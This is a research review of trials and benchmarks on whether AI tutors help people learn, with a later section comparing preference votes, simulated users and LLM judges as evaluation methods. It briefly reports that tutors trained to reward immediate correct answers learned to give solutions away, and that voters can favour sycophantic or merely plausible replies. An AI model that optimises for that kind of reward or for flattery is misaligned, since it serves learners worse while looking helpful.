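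The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged between 65% and 67%, depending on the published figure used. The difference was large, at 0.74 standard deviations, and was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. People without AI ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin suspect they learned from fixing them. The group without AI knew more about Trio even though four of its 26 members didn't finish the second task.

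Screen recordings showed large differences within the AI group. Four people left all the coding to the assistant, finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only conceptual questions, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65%. Altogether, the 12 people who used the assistant in ways that kept them thinking averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. As in the fractions experiment, better programmers may have been more likely to choose the habits that kept them thinking, which could explain some of the difference.

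The participants received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to stop and learn. Many real jobs create the same pressure. Anthropic, which supported the research and sells coding assistants, acknowledges that a quiz taken minutes after the task may not predict how skilled a programmer becomes. An assistant that gives worse results in the first half-hour could still help someone who uses Trio for a year.

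### Trials in which students learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, also used GPT-4o but got the opposite result. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a 500-word essay on it. All the students could use the web and the library, and half could also use AI. They then took a short test, and about a week later they came back for a longer test and a second essay. They had no help with any of these. The researchers hadn't told them to expect more assessments.

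The group with AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the first test, where the other group averaged 56.3%. A week later, it was still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, though this difference was just short of statistical significance. Graders also rated the AI group's unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher.

Cheating may explain some of the first gain, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test. When Contractor and Reyes left out students who admitted breaking the rules, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so its smaller result is more trustworthy.

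*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) tested a Google model trained for teaching on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform gave them a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with the model. Human tutors read every message from the model before the pupil saw it, and they approved 76.4% with almost no changes. The table shows how often pupils answered correctly afterwards.

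| | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The model's lead over written hints fell from about 28 points on the repeated question to 10 on the next topic. The questions differ, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but getting a question right just after a tutor explains it is weak evidence of learning. The model's 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

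Like GPT Tutor, the model had notes on the mistake behind each wrong answer, and it asked questions instead of giving solutions. When tutors rewrote its messages, their most common reason was to change the pace, often because pupils who already had the answer were tired of explaining it. The trial therefore supports using the model under a tutor's supervision, and an unsupervised model might have frustrated more pupils.

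In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing exercises for students who all had the same chatbot. They analysed results from 770 students at ten high schools in Taipei who took a five-month Python course. The chatbot avoided giving answers until a student had made a real effort. One group worked through a fixed series of problems, from easy to hard. For the other group, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

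The algorithm estimated the student's starting level, how good they could become with enough practice, and how fast they were learning. After each problem, it updated these estimates based on how many serious attempts the student had needed and how they had talked to the chatbot, such as whether they asked what a line of code meant or demanded the answer. It then simulated many possible series of problems and gave the student the first problem from the series with the best predicted result.

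Students with the adaptive exercises scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI at the end of the course. Because both groups used the same chatbot, this is a clearer example than the Turkish trial of how one model can produce different results. However, the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the chatbot itself helped.

A favourable trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared AI with active learning in a college physics course. As Contractor and Reyes point out, such a trial measures the value of AI relative to that kind of class, not to whatever students would otherwise do. Students in the trial also chose how long to spend, so the result reflects both how much they learned per hour and how many hours they spent.

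People can learn even from complete solutions. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), a study of 274 people, found that ChatGPT-written mathematics help based on worked solutions led to learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who got no help.

### Why the results differ

The table lists effects on unaided tests in standard deviations. The tests differ too much for the sizes to be strictly comparable.

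| Trial | What the AI group had | What the control group had | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4, answers on request | Textbook and notes | −0.2 |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4, hints and teachers' notes | Textbook and notes | about 0 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | GPT-5, answers on request | Old solutions | −0.20 |
| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o as a coding assistant | No AI | −0.74 |
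| Contractor and Reyes | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Web and library | +0.28, then +0.21 a week later |
| Chung and colleagues | Chatbot and adaptive exercises | Same chatbot, fixed exercises | +0.15 |

Model quality doesn't explain the pattern. The largest loss and the largest gain both occurred with GPT-4o, and there was also a loss with GPT-5, the newest model in the table.

A better explanation is that the results depended on whether the AI did the work that the test later measured. The Turkish exam repeated the kinds of problems that students had just practised, so those who copied the practice answers had not prepared for it. At Middlebury, the test covered facts and mechanisms, and students most often used ChatGPT to explain concepts. Students with AI also spent a little less of their time writing and a little more reading and searching. On this view, asking AI how gene editing works is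 a way of studying, unlike asking it for the answer to 5/6 − 1/3.

This can't be the full explanation, because some Middlebury students let ChatGPT draft their essays, and their group still wrote better essays without it a week later. However, the later essays were on the same topic, so knowing more about it would have helped. The few students who had mostly left the writing to AI showed no such gain.

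Motivation probably matters too. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and gave them lottery tickets for correct test answers, while Shen and Tamkin asked programmers to hurry. But the Turkish exam counted towards students' grades, and many of them copied anyway. The Middlebury students may have been better at managing their studying. They were older, their average grade was 3.68 out of 4, and most of them already used AI.

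Experience may help people learn from AI, but the evidence is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, however, programmers without AI scored higher at every level of experience, and Bastani and colleagues found little sign that the harm depended on students' earlier grades.

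### Whether students use the help they have

The average benefit of an AI tutor depends on how many students use it. At Middlebury, about 30% of the students with access to AI didn't use it, although each had a ChatGPT account open in front of them. The 7.2-point gain is an average over everyone with access. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the students who used AI because they had access gained 10.4 points. If the gain per user stayed the same but only one student in ten used the tool, the average gain would be about 1 point, too small for most trials to detect.

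The other favourable trials gave students less choice. The UK platform started a tutoring chat as soon as a pupil made a mistake, and the Taipei students had to finish their homework on the platform to earn a certificate that counted for college applications. A school that only offers students a login should expect a smaller effect.

At home, a student whose tutor will only give hints can also ask ChatGPT instead. In the Turkish trial, the laptops opened straight to the assigned tutor, and staff made sure that students used nothing else. FutureEd's *From the Field* cites an Anthropic report that many college students appear to use AI to get answers. A hint-giving tutor may therefore help least with homework, where most of the copying is likely to happen.

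### How long the effects last

Students took most of these tests minutes after they stopped using the AI, and few studies of any kind have followed students for long. Chung and colleagues examined a review of ChatGPT experiments published between late 2022 and early 2025. Of the 44 that measured learning, 31 lasted eight weeks or less, and the typical study had about 36 students in each group.

Chung's students used their tutor for five months, but they took the exam as the course ended, so the result doesn't show how much they remembered by the autumn. A later test could make AI look either worse or better for learning. People might forget an explanation they read in ChatGPT faster than one they worked out themselves, or a programmer who learned little about Trio in the first half-hour might catch up within days.

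Companies have enormous records of the tasks people do with AI, but Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that these records don't show whether people become able to do the tasks alone. Fan proposes asking some users for permission to link their records to tests they take without AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

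The few results measured after a delay conflict. The Middlebury students who had used AI to learn about an unfamiliar topic were still slightly ahead after a week. In a trial by Barcaui (2025), which Liu and colleagues cite, undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting loss.

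## Whether better problem solvers make better tutors

Model quality didn't explain which of the learning trials helped students, but few of those trials compared several models under the same conditions. Other studies have, either by grading models' replies to a student or by measuring what students learn from them. Models that are better at mathematics don't reliably write better tutoring replies. In a trial with 2,383 people, AI tutoring clearly worked, but the trial couldn't show whether some models taught better than others.

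### Separate scores for solving and teaching

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) scored eight models separately on mathematics and teaching. For the main mathematics score, a model solves school word problems from GSM8K. For the main teaching score, it reads a conversation in which a student has made a mistake and writes the teacher's next reply. A judge model then chooses between this reply and a human teacher's. Macina and colleagues trained the judge on pairs of stronger and weaker teaching replies, so it rates questions and hints above replies that give away the answer.

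| Model | Problems solved | Reply preferred to the teacher's | Same, with teaching instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model | 88% | 6% | 7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, a small general model | 60% | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro, a Google model for teaching | 94% | 64% | 68% |

Macina and colleagues conclude that training a model to solve problems tends to weaken its teaching, and vice versa. The mathematics model fits this pattern, since it solved far more problems than the small Llama model, but the judge almost never preferred its replies.

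The other models don't fit this pattern as well. LearnLM had the highest score in mathematics and tied for the highest in teaching. Across all eight models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.06, which is essentially no relationship. Without the mathematics model, it is about +0.33. Neither figure is precise with so few models, but they suggest that a mathematics score is a poor guide to teaching, not that good solvers teach badly.

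Instructions also made a large difference. GPT-4o's teaching score rose from 50% to 82% when the prompt listed good habits, such as asking guiding questions and not overwhelming the student. In the Turkish trial, too, one model had very different effects under different instructions.

A tutor must also be able to reach the right answer after a student proposes a wrong one, which ordinary mathematics tests don't measure. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B solved almost the same share of problems (90% and 91%). When a student had already proposed a wrong answer, GPT-4o still reached the right one 84% of the time, compared with only 19% for Llama.

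The teaching score rewards hints even when a student needs a worked example. No student read the replies, so the benchmark can't show whether hints or worked examples would have taught more.

### Whether KMP-Bench finds the same trade-off

A later benchmark, KMP-Bench, confirms part of this result. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, which covers mathematics from kindergarten to grade 8. The tested model receives a tutoring conversation cut off just before the tutor speaks, along with a teaching principle to use, such as explaining, questioning or giving feedback. A judge model compares the tested model's reply with the original tutor's on several criteria, and the teaching score is based on how often the judge prefers the tested model's reply. For the solving score, the tested model works through three linked problems of increasing difficulty,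 and only the last one counts.

| Model | Solving | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.2 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 83.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 76.1 | 23.6 |
| KMP-LM-7B | 77.5 | 37.0 |

At both sizes, the mathematics version solved problems slightly better but taught much worse. A school choosing between the two largest models by their solving scores would see a difference of 1 point and might pick the one that scored 27.5 points lower in teaching.

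But training can improve both teaching and solving. Shi and colleagues trained a mathematics model on 150,000 tutoring conversations, mixed with general ones, to make KMP-LM-7B. It scored higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B in both skills, but still taught less well than the general model of the same size, which hadn't been specially trained as a tutor.

The mathematics models may have become worse at following instructions rather than at teaching. KMP-Bench gives the tutor detailed instructions, and Huan and colleagues found that one way of training a model on mathematics badly damaged its ability to follow instructions. The mathematics models were also poor at diagnosing mistakes. On a test that required finding a student's first error, explaining it and correcting the solution, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 3.4, compared with 34.9 for the general model and 49.0 for KMP-LM-7B.

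People who checked 300 of the replies agreed with the judge on about 90% of the criteria, so human graders would probably give similar scores. However, language models wrote the conversations, including the student's side, and real students may be confused in less orderly ways.

### Why training for correct answers can give them away

Suppose a student thinks that 3/4 + 1/8 is 4/12. An AI tutor can reply "7/8" or ask how many eighths make 3/4. If the developer rewards the tutor whenever the student ends up with the right answer, replying "7/8" is safer because the student can copy it, while the question takes longer and may not work. Over many such conversations, the tutor learns to give answers.

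*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a review of research on AI tutors by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues (2025) trained tutors by reinforcement learning in conversations with simulated students. Putting more weight on solving the problem immediately made the tutors reveal more solutions. Stricter teaching requirements reduced this, but the simulated students then finished fewer problems.

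Developers can instead reward a tutor partly for the predicted chance that the student will get the next step right, an approach the review describes. This target is closer to learning, but it depends on how accurate the prediction is. An earlier study in the review also found that training on tutoring conversations made models less factual and worse at reasoning.

Even products meant for learning can reveal too much of a solution. *MMTutorBench* (Yang, Guo et al., 2025) gave models pictures of partly solved problems and asked for help with the next step only. A judge model marked each reply on six yes-or-no criteria, including whether it stayed within the current step. Only 11% of replies from ChatGPT's study mode with GPT-4o met that criterion. Study mode's total score was 3.15 out of 6, slightly below ordinary GPT-4o's 3.21. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 4.69, and human experts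 scored 5.85 on a subset of the problems.

The problem worsened in longer conversations. GPT-5 stayed within the current step in 18% of its second replies and 9% of its third replies, although it became slightly better at identifying the key idea. When the student asked for a deeper justification, it never stayed within the step.

A reply that gives away too much of the solution may still be useful, since a student may study the solution instead of copying it. Neither benchmark scores nor simulated students can reliably show how often real students study it.

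### Larger models and higher ratings

*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, a study from December 2025, is more favourable to stronger models. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025) analysed 2,444 replies to students' mistakes in 296 conversations. Expert tutors, novice tutors and seven language models had responded to the same mistakes. People had rated whether each reply recognised the mistake, showed where it was, gave guidance and made the next step clear.

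Larger models generally received higher ratings than smaller ones, and the best came close to the expert tutors. Among the small models, Phi-3 did about as badly as the novices, but Mistral 7B did consistently well. GPT-4 was good at finding mistakes but weaker at telling students what to do next, which was the experts' greatest relative strength.

These ratings are compatible with MathTutorBench's results because the two measure different parts of teaching. Two of the four ratings reward finding the student's mistake, which is easier for a model that can solve the problem. None of the four penalises giving away the answer, whereas MathTutorBench's judge does. A larger model could therefore get better ratings here without being any better at withholding the answer.

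Replies also got higher ratings when they pressed the student to check an answer or explain their reasoning, and lower ratings when they were more polite. The models were more polite than the experts and generally pressed students less. Praise such as "That is a good try" encourages a student but doesn't help them find the error. Still, Abdulsalam and Aroyehun looked at single replies from models that are now old, and they didn't measure whether any student learned from the replies.

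### A trial that measured learning

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2026 that tested 2,383 adults, most aged 18 to 24, on questions like those in the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Former GRE question writers helped create new questions, so the AI models couldn't have seen them in training.

Each participant first took a 27-question test in either mathematics or verbal reasoning, and a few took part in both. After reviewing their mistakes for about five minutes, they spent an hour in one of three randomly assigned conditions: chatting with one of 13 AI tutors, talking with an experienced human tutor on a video call, or, in the control group, watching educational videos unrelated to the GRE. Everyone then took a second test without help, with different questions that matched the first test's in topic and difficulty.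 About half the participants took the two tests in the opposite order.

The AI tutors all had the same short instructions for each subject. They saw the student's first test, planned a lesson, wrote practice problems and taught by text. None had access to the second test.

The control group improved by 7.8 percentage points, presumably from practice and from reviewing its mistakes. After adjustment for starting scores, people with AI tutors gained 6.15 points more than the control group (margin of error 4.08 to 8.21), or between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. So claim 4, that people do better with the model than without it, holds here even on an unaided test, at least right after the lesson and compared with no tutoring.

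AI and human tutoring produced similar gains. The AI groups gained 0.58 points less overall, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 less to 1.03 more. They gained slightly more in mathematics and about 2 points less in verbal reasoning, where the study didn't establish that the two kinds of tutoring were equivalent.

### Tutors that experts could tell apart

Northcutt and colleagues also had 51 experienced tutors compare pairs of AI lesson plans for the same student, without knowing which models had written them. In 2,028 reviews, the tutors showed clear preferences and generally favoured Anthropic's models, especially Claude Opus. They judged Opus 5's plans significantly differently from the plans of 9 of the 12 other entries.

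The researchers also scored the tutoring conversations, using simple rules to detect six habits that earlier research associates with good teaching. These include asking students to explain their thinking and inviting them to try a problem early. The table shows the average percentage of sessions in which each habit appeared and the students' average gain between the two tests.

| Tutor | Teaching habits | Gain in points (95% interval) |
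|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 12.6 (9.8 to 15.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest effort tested | 87% | 16.0 (13.7 to 18.4) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 13.0 (10.9 to 15.0) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 13.1 (10.7 to 15.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 15.4 (13.1 to 17.8) |
| Human tutors | 61% | 14.9 (12.4 to 17.3) |

Across the 12 AI tutors tested in both subjects, the rank correlation between these teaching habits and learning gains is about zero. Opus 5 showed the most of these habits, but its students' average gain ranked tenth. The human tutors showed the fewest, yet their students gained more than those of most AI tutors. The human tutors spoke instead of typing, so the rules may have missed some of what they did.

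Another surprising result is that GPT-5.4 mini's students gained almost as much as the average, even though they disputed its answers to about 11% of the mathematics practice problems, the highest rate for any tutor. Some of the students may have been mistaken, but a weak problem solver can easily write a wrong answer key.

Speed may be part of the explanation. GPT-5.4 mini typically replied in 1.9 seconds and GPT-5.5 Pro in 31. In the mathematics sessions, students who got faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems learned more. Slow replies could therefore offset some of a knowledgeable tutor's advantage. But keen or able students may send more messages, solve more problems and learn more regardless of reply speed, and faster tutors did not produce larger gains on average.

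### What the lack of a difference can show

The differences in learning among the 12 AI tutors could easily have been due to chance. The test for any difference gave a p-value of 0.755, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. (This includes a correction for running three such tests, so the uncorrected value could be as low as about 0.25.)

It would be a mistake to conclude that all the models teach equally well. Students' gains varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 16.4 points, and each tutor had only about 160 sessions. The standard error of the difference between two tutors' averages is therefore about

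16.4 × √(2/160) ≈ 1.8 points

To have an 80% chance of being detected, a true difference between two tutors must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or roughly 5 points. That is almost as large as the 6.15-point benefit of AI tutoring. Adjusting for students' first test scores makes the comparison slightly more sensitive. However, the 5-point figure applies to one pair of tutors chosen in advance. Comparing all 66 possible pairs, with a strict correction for the number of tests, would require a difference of nearly 8 points.

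If one tutor really adds 4.5 points to what students would gain without tutoring and another adds 7.5, the second is two-thirds more effective, a difference that would matter to a school. A direct comparison with 160 sessions per tutor would miss that difference more than 60% of the time. Reliably detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 1,050 sessions per tutor.

The ranking of the tutors is just as uncertain. If all 12 were equally good, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest averages, and the actual gap was 3.9. So Opus 5's tenth place isn't evidence that it teaches badly, and the near-zero correlation between teaching habits and gains isn't good evidence that those habits don't matter.

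The results make very large differences unlikely, because the trial would probably have detected it if students had gained 6 points more with one model than with another. Stronger models could still have smaller advantages. Students tended to gain slightly more with more expensive tutors, with a rank correlation of 0.38, but chance could easily produce that with 12 tutors. Price is also only a rough measure of problem-solving ability, and Northcutt and colleagues didn't compare students' gains with the models' own scores on the GRE questions.

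For learning, the trial therefore neither supports nor refutes claim 2, that people do better with the higher-scoring model. It does show that high expert ratings don't guarantee a noticeably larger learning gain.

### How closely a small model matched human tutors

Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download, met the study's standard for equivalence with human tutors. An hour with it cost about 7 cents in computing, compared with an assumed $75 for a human tutor. At those prices, Gemma was about 918 times cheaper per point gained.

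However, the standard for equivalence was generous. It allowed a difference of up to 4.09 points in either direction, and human tutoring improved scores by only 7.04 points more than the control condition. A tutor could therefore provide less than half of that benefit and still count as equivalent. Gemma's estimated gain was 1.09 points below the human tutors', with a 90% confidence interval from 3.93 points below to 1.75 above, so it passed narrowly. Northcutt and colleagues also tested 12 AI tutors this way, six of which passed, without correcting for the number of tests.

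The low price makes Gemma attractive even if it is somewhat worse. A student who can't afford $75 an hour is choosing between Gemma and no tutor, so the comparison with the control group matters more for that student.

In the same paper, the top-scoring AI tutor in each subject area beat the human average in five of seven areas. This is weak evidence that AI tutors are better than human ones, because the highest of 13 uncertain averages is probably inflated by luck, and the top tutor changed from one area to the next.

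### Other limits of the trial

No group worked through GRE practice problems for an hour without a tutor. The 6.15-point benefit therefore combines the effect of a tutor with the effect of practice, and a book of problems with an answer key might have produced much of it. If most of the benefit came from practice, even large differences in how well models explain things would have little effect on the gains.

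The second test came right after the lesson, so it did not measure how much students remembered a month later. The analysis left out 186 AI sessions, mainly because the student had barely used the tutor, but restoring nearly all of them hardly changed the comparison with human tutors. Participants had volunteered for a paid study, and students may use the tutor less outside one.

The comparison with human tutors uses only 140 sessions, with nine tutors in each subject, so a few unusually good or bad tutors could have shifted the average. Leaving out one tutor at a time didn't change the overall conclusion, but a simpler analysis that grouped students by tutor did not establish equivalence in either subject.

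Different instructions might also have changed the results. In separate groups of mathematics students, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash produced gains about 4 to 5 points larger with more detailed instructions. In an earlier pilot with other models, gains were smaller with more detailed instructions. Neither result was statistically significant. A school may therefore gain as much from testing instructions as from changing models.

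Handshake AI ran and funded the study and recruited the students through its own platform. It published the data and code, so others can check the analysis. The evidence does not fully support, particularly in verbal reasoning, its conclusion that "AI is as good as expert human tutors" for learning gains on these tests.

### How often studies measure learning

Trials like this are rare. Adak and colleagues rated 88 studies of AI tutoring, published between 2022 and August 2026, on a five-level scale according to the strongest evidence each provided about learners.

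| Strongest evidence in the study | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| How a component or single response performs | 12 |
| How good the teaching looks to people or automated judges | 49 |
| What happens in later tasks or conversations | 17 |
| How much real people learned | 9 |
| Whether learning lasted or carried over to new material | 1 |

Only 10 of the 88 studies measured human learning, and just one of those measured lasting learning or transfer. The ladder ranks studies by what they can show about learners, not by how well they were done. A careful benchmark on the second step, where MathTutorBench is, may be better research than a poor trial on the fourth. Many of the 88 had other aims, such as building a simulated student, so the lack of a trial isn't always a flaw.

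The review undercounts trials that measure learning. Its 88 studies don't include the Turkish or Middlebury trials, and StudentBench appeared after its cut-off date. Even with these included, researchers judge the quality of teaching far more often than they measure its results.

Adak and colleagues conclude that AI tutors can help people learn, depending on how they teach, whether students engage with them, what the alternative is and when students are tested. The conversational tutor Ruffle&Riley made students more engaged, but they didn't learn significantly more in the short term than students who read the material. In a two-year school experiment with Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, access alone didn't lead to much real tutoring. The one study on the top step, by Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026), tested students again after a delay. According to the review, it shows that immediate success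 and lasting learning don't always occur together.

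## How to measure whether users benefit

Trials that measure what people achieve or learn are rare, partly because they are slow and expensive. Evaluators have three cheaper options. They can ask people which of two replies they prefer, have a language model play the user, or have a language model judge how a chatbot treats the user. The table compares these methods with randomized trials. The claims concern how well users do (claim 1), how models rank (claim 2), how much models differ (claim 3) and whether people do better with a model than without it (claim 4).

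| Method | What it observes | Main costs | Claims it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference votes | Which reply people like better | Little with volunteers, about £2 per comparison with paid participants | 2, but only for satisfaction |
| Simulated users | Conversations and results, with a language model as the user | Computing | 1 to 3, if the simulator behaves like real people |
| LLM judges | How the model behaves | Computing and some expert checking | None directly |
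| Randomized trials | What people achieve with and without the model | Participants' pay and months of work | 4, and also 1 to 3 if the trial includes several models |

### Preference votes

Arena, the best-known voting site, sends a visitor's question to two unnamed models and shows their replies side by side. The visitor can pick one reply, declare a tie or reject both. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear right after the vote, and only votes on unnamed models count towards the ranking.

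Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like the rating system for chess players. On the usual scale, if two models have ratings A and B, the chance that a voter prefers the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, excluding ties. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page from April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking.

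*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed 128,317 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, using a language model's ratings of the accuracy of every reply. Accuracy mattered more to voters than any other feature, though people differed widely in how much weight they gave it and in their tastes for length and tables. Only 9% of the variation in accuracy was between models, and the rest was between replies from the same model.

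Fradkin and colleagues also estimated how much people would gain from a model that suited their own tastes. If each person used the single model that suited them best, 53% would use a model other than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best choice for the average user. But the replies they got would beat Gemini's only 55% of the time. Picking the best of ten finished replies to each question raised this to 65%, and the winning replies came from models with lower benchmark scores on average. These figures are predictions from a statistical model, not new votes. They suggest that someone choosing a single model loses little by ignoring personal taste, but that a service could gain more by generating ten replies and showing the one that suits the user best.

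People who vote on AI replies can only reward accuracy they recognise. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) warns that voting favours replies that seem helpful and does little to enforce factual correctness. Someone who asks about a rash may vote for a wrong diagnosis because it is easier to understand.

User votes also reflect how replies are presented. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare AI replies. Replies with more bold text and more varied vocabulary won more often. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into about 53 to 47. Adjusting the ranking for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

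This doesn't prove that anyone was fooled, since bold text can help a reader find the answer and a longer reply may be more complete. The adjusted ranking didn't clearly agree with independent tests of capability better than the unadjusted one did, so Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the same arena, adds that fast replies may seem more reliable and that some people may vote without reading both replies carefully.

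Developers can also benefit from luck by publishing only the best of several versions. When Singh and colleagues simulated this with ten versions, it raised the highest score by about 100 points. Arena still allows developers to test several versions, but it now marks a score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. The new votes should remove most of the luck, but not the advantage of having picked the version that Arena's voters like best. Arena earns its income by selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies.

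HUMAINE, a ranking by the recruitment platform Prolific, addresses some of these problems. Arena relies on volunteers who can vote after one reply, whereas HUMAINE used 23,404 paid participants in the UK and the US, balanced by age, ethnicity and politics, with results adjusted to match census data (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). Participants chose their own topic and sent at least three messages, each to the same two models. They then picked a winner overall and on four qualities, such as reasoning and communication style. Participants earned £9 an hour and a comparison took about 15 minutes, so each comparison cost roughly £2.25 in pay.

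In the broader sample, a model's rank differed by an average of 2.8 places between age groups, about twice as much as between ethnic or political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among British people aged 55 and over. A ranking based mostly on young enthusiasts could therefore mislead a company whose customers are retired. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall but ranked 13th on HELM, a collection of technical benchmarks.

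On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of HUMAINE's comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when people judged which model was better overall. The models may have been similar, but a chat about football or cooking also gives people little reason to check whether a model is safe. HUMAINE also sends the same messages to both models, so a follow-up question that suits one reply may make little sense after the other.

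Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* presents HUMAINE as a measure of real-world performance, but HUMAINE, like Arena, records what people prefer. Neither ranking includes people working without AI, so neither can test claim 4. Even a vote that both replies are bad doesn't show that the voter would have done better alone. The experiments on sycophancy also found that people can prefer the reply that serves them worse.

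### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person who wants something from the model under test. The evaluator gives it a goal, such as returning a pair of shoes, and passes messages between the two models until the simulated user has finished. A program or another model then scores the result. The evaluator can run thousands of these conversations overnight and repeat them whenever a new model comes out.

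For ChatBench, their study of people answering MMLU questions with a chatbot, Chang and colleagues also built a simulator in which GPT-4o played the user. They gave GPT-4o a question and told it to write a first message to the chatbot. After each reply, GPT-4o had to either choose a final answer or write another message. They then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on real participants' conversations about 237 questions and tested it on the other 159. The table shows how closely each method's accuracy on individual questions correlated with real users' accuracy.

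| Method | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulator after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Fine-tuning the simulator raised the correlation by 22 to 26 points. Before fine-tuning, the simulator was a worse predictor than the model's own free-text score, which requires no simulated user. The simulator rarely made the mistakes that people make, so it greatly overestimated their accuracy. After fine-tuning, it was clearly better than the model's own score for GPT-4o but only slightly better for Llama.

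The test also used new questions with the same two chatbots, so the results don't show whether the simulator can predict how people will do with a model they have never used, which is what a developer would most like to know.

A simulator without this kind of training was a poor match for the real participants in the Oxford medical trial. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model in place of each participant, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with less than 34.5% for real participants using the same models. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

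Simulated patients gave overly optimistic results and were also a poor guide to which cases real people would struggle with. Their scores for naming conditions bore no relation to real participants' scores, and their scores for choosing what to do were only weakly related. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario for choosing what to do, real people scored about 2 to 3 points higher, with wide margins of error.

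One reason for these failures is that simulated users are too easy to help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline passengers and shoppers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators, and 15% of people's turns were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. A simulated customer might give a name, email address and order number at once, when a real one would just ask for help with a return. More capable models didn't reliably simulate users more realistically.

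Participants and the benchmark's automatic check also disagreed about what counted as success. Participants said that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check had succeeded, and that a third of those that passed had failed or only partly succeeded. The participants weren't necessarily right, since a customer may not notice that the agent broke the airline's rules. They were also only acting as customers, and real customers with a cancelled flight may be even less cooperative.

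Training simulators on real conversations may help, but the evidence is mixed. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with an ordinary role-playing simulator scored higher in simulation, but people preferred it to the original assistant only 51% of the time. They preferred the copy trained with a simulator built from real users' messages 58% of the time.

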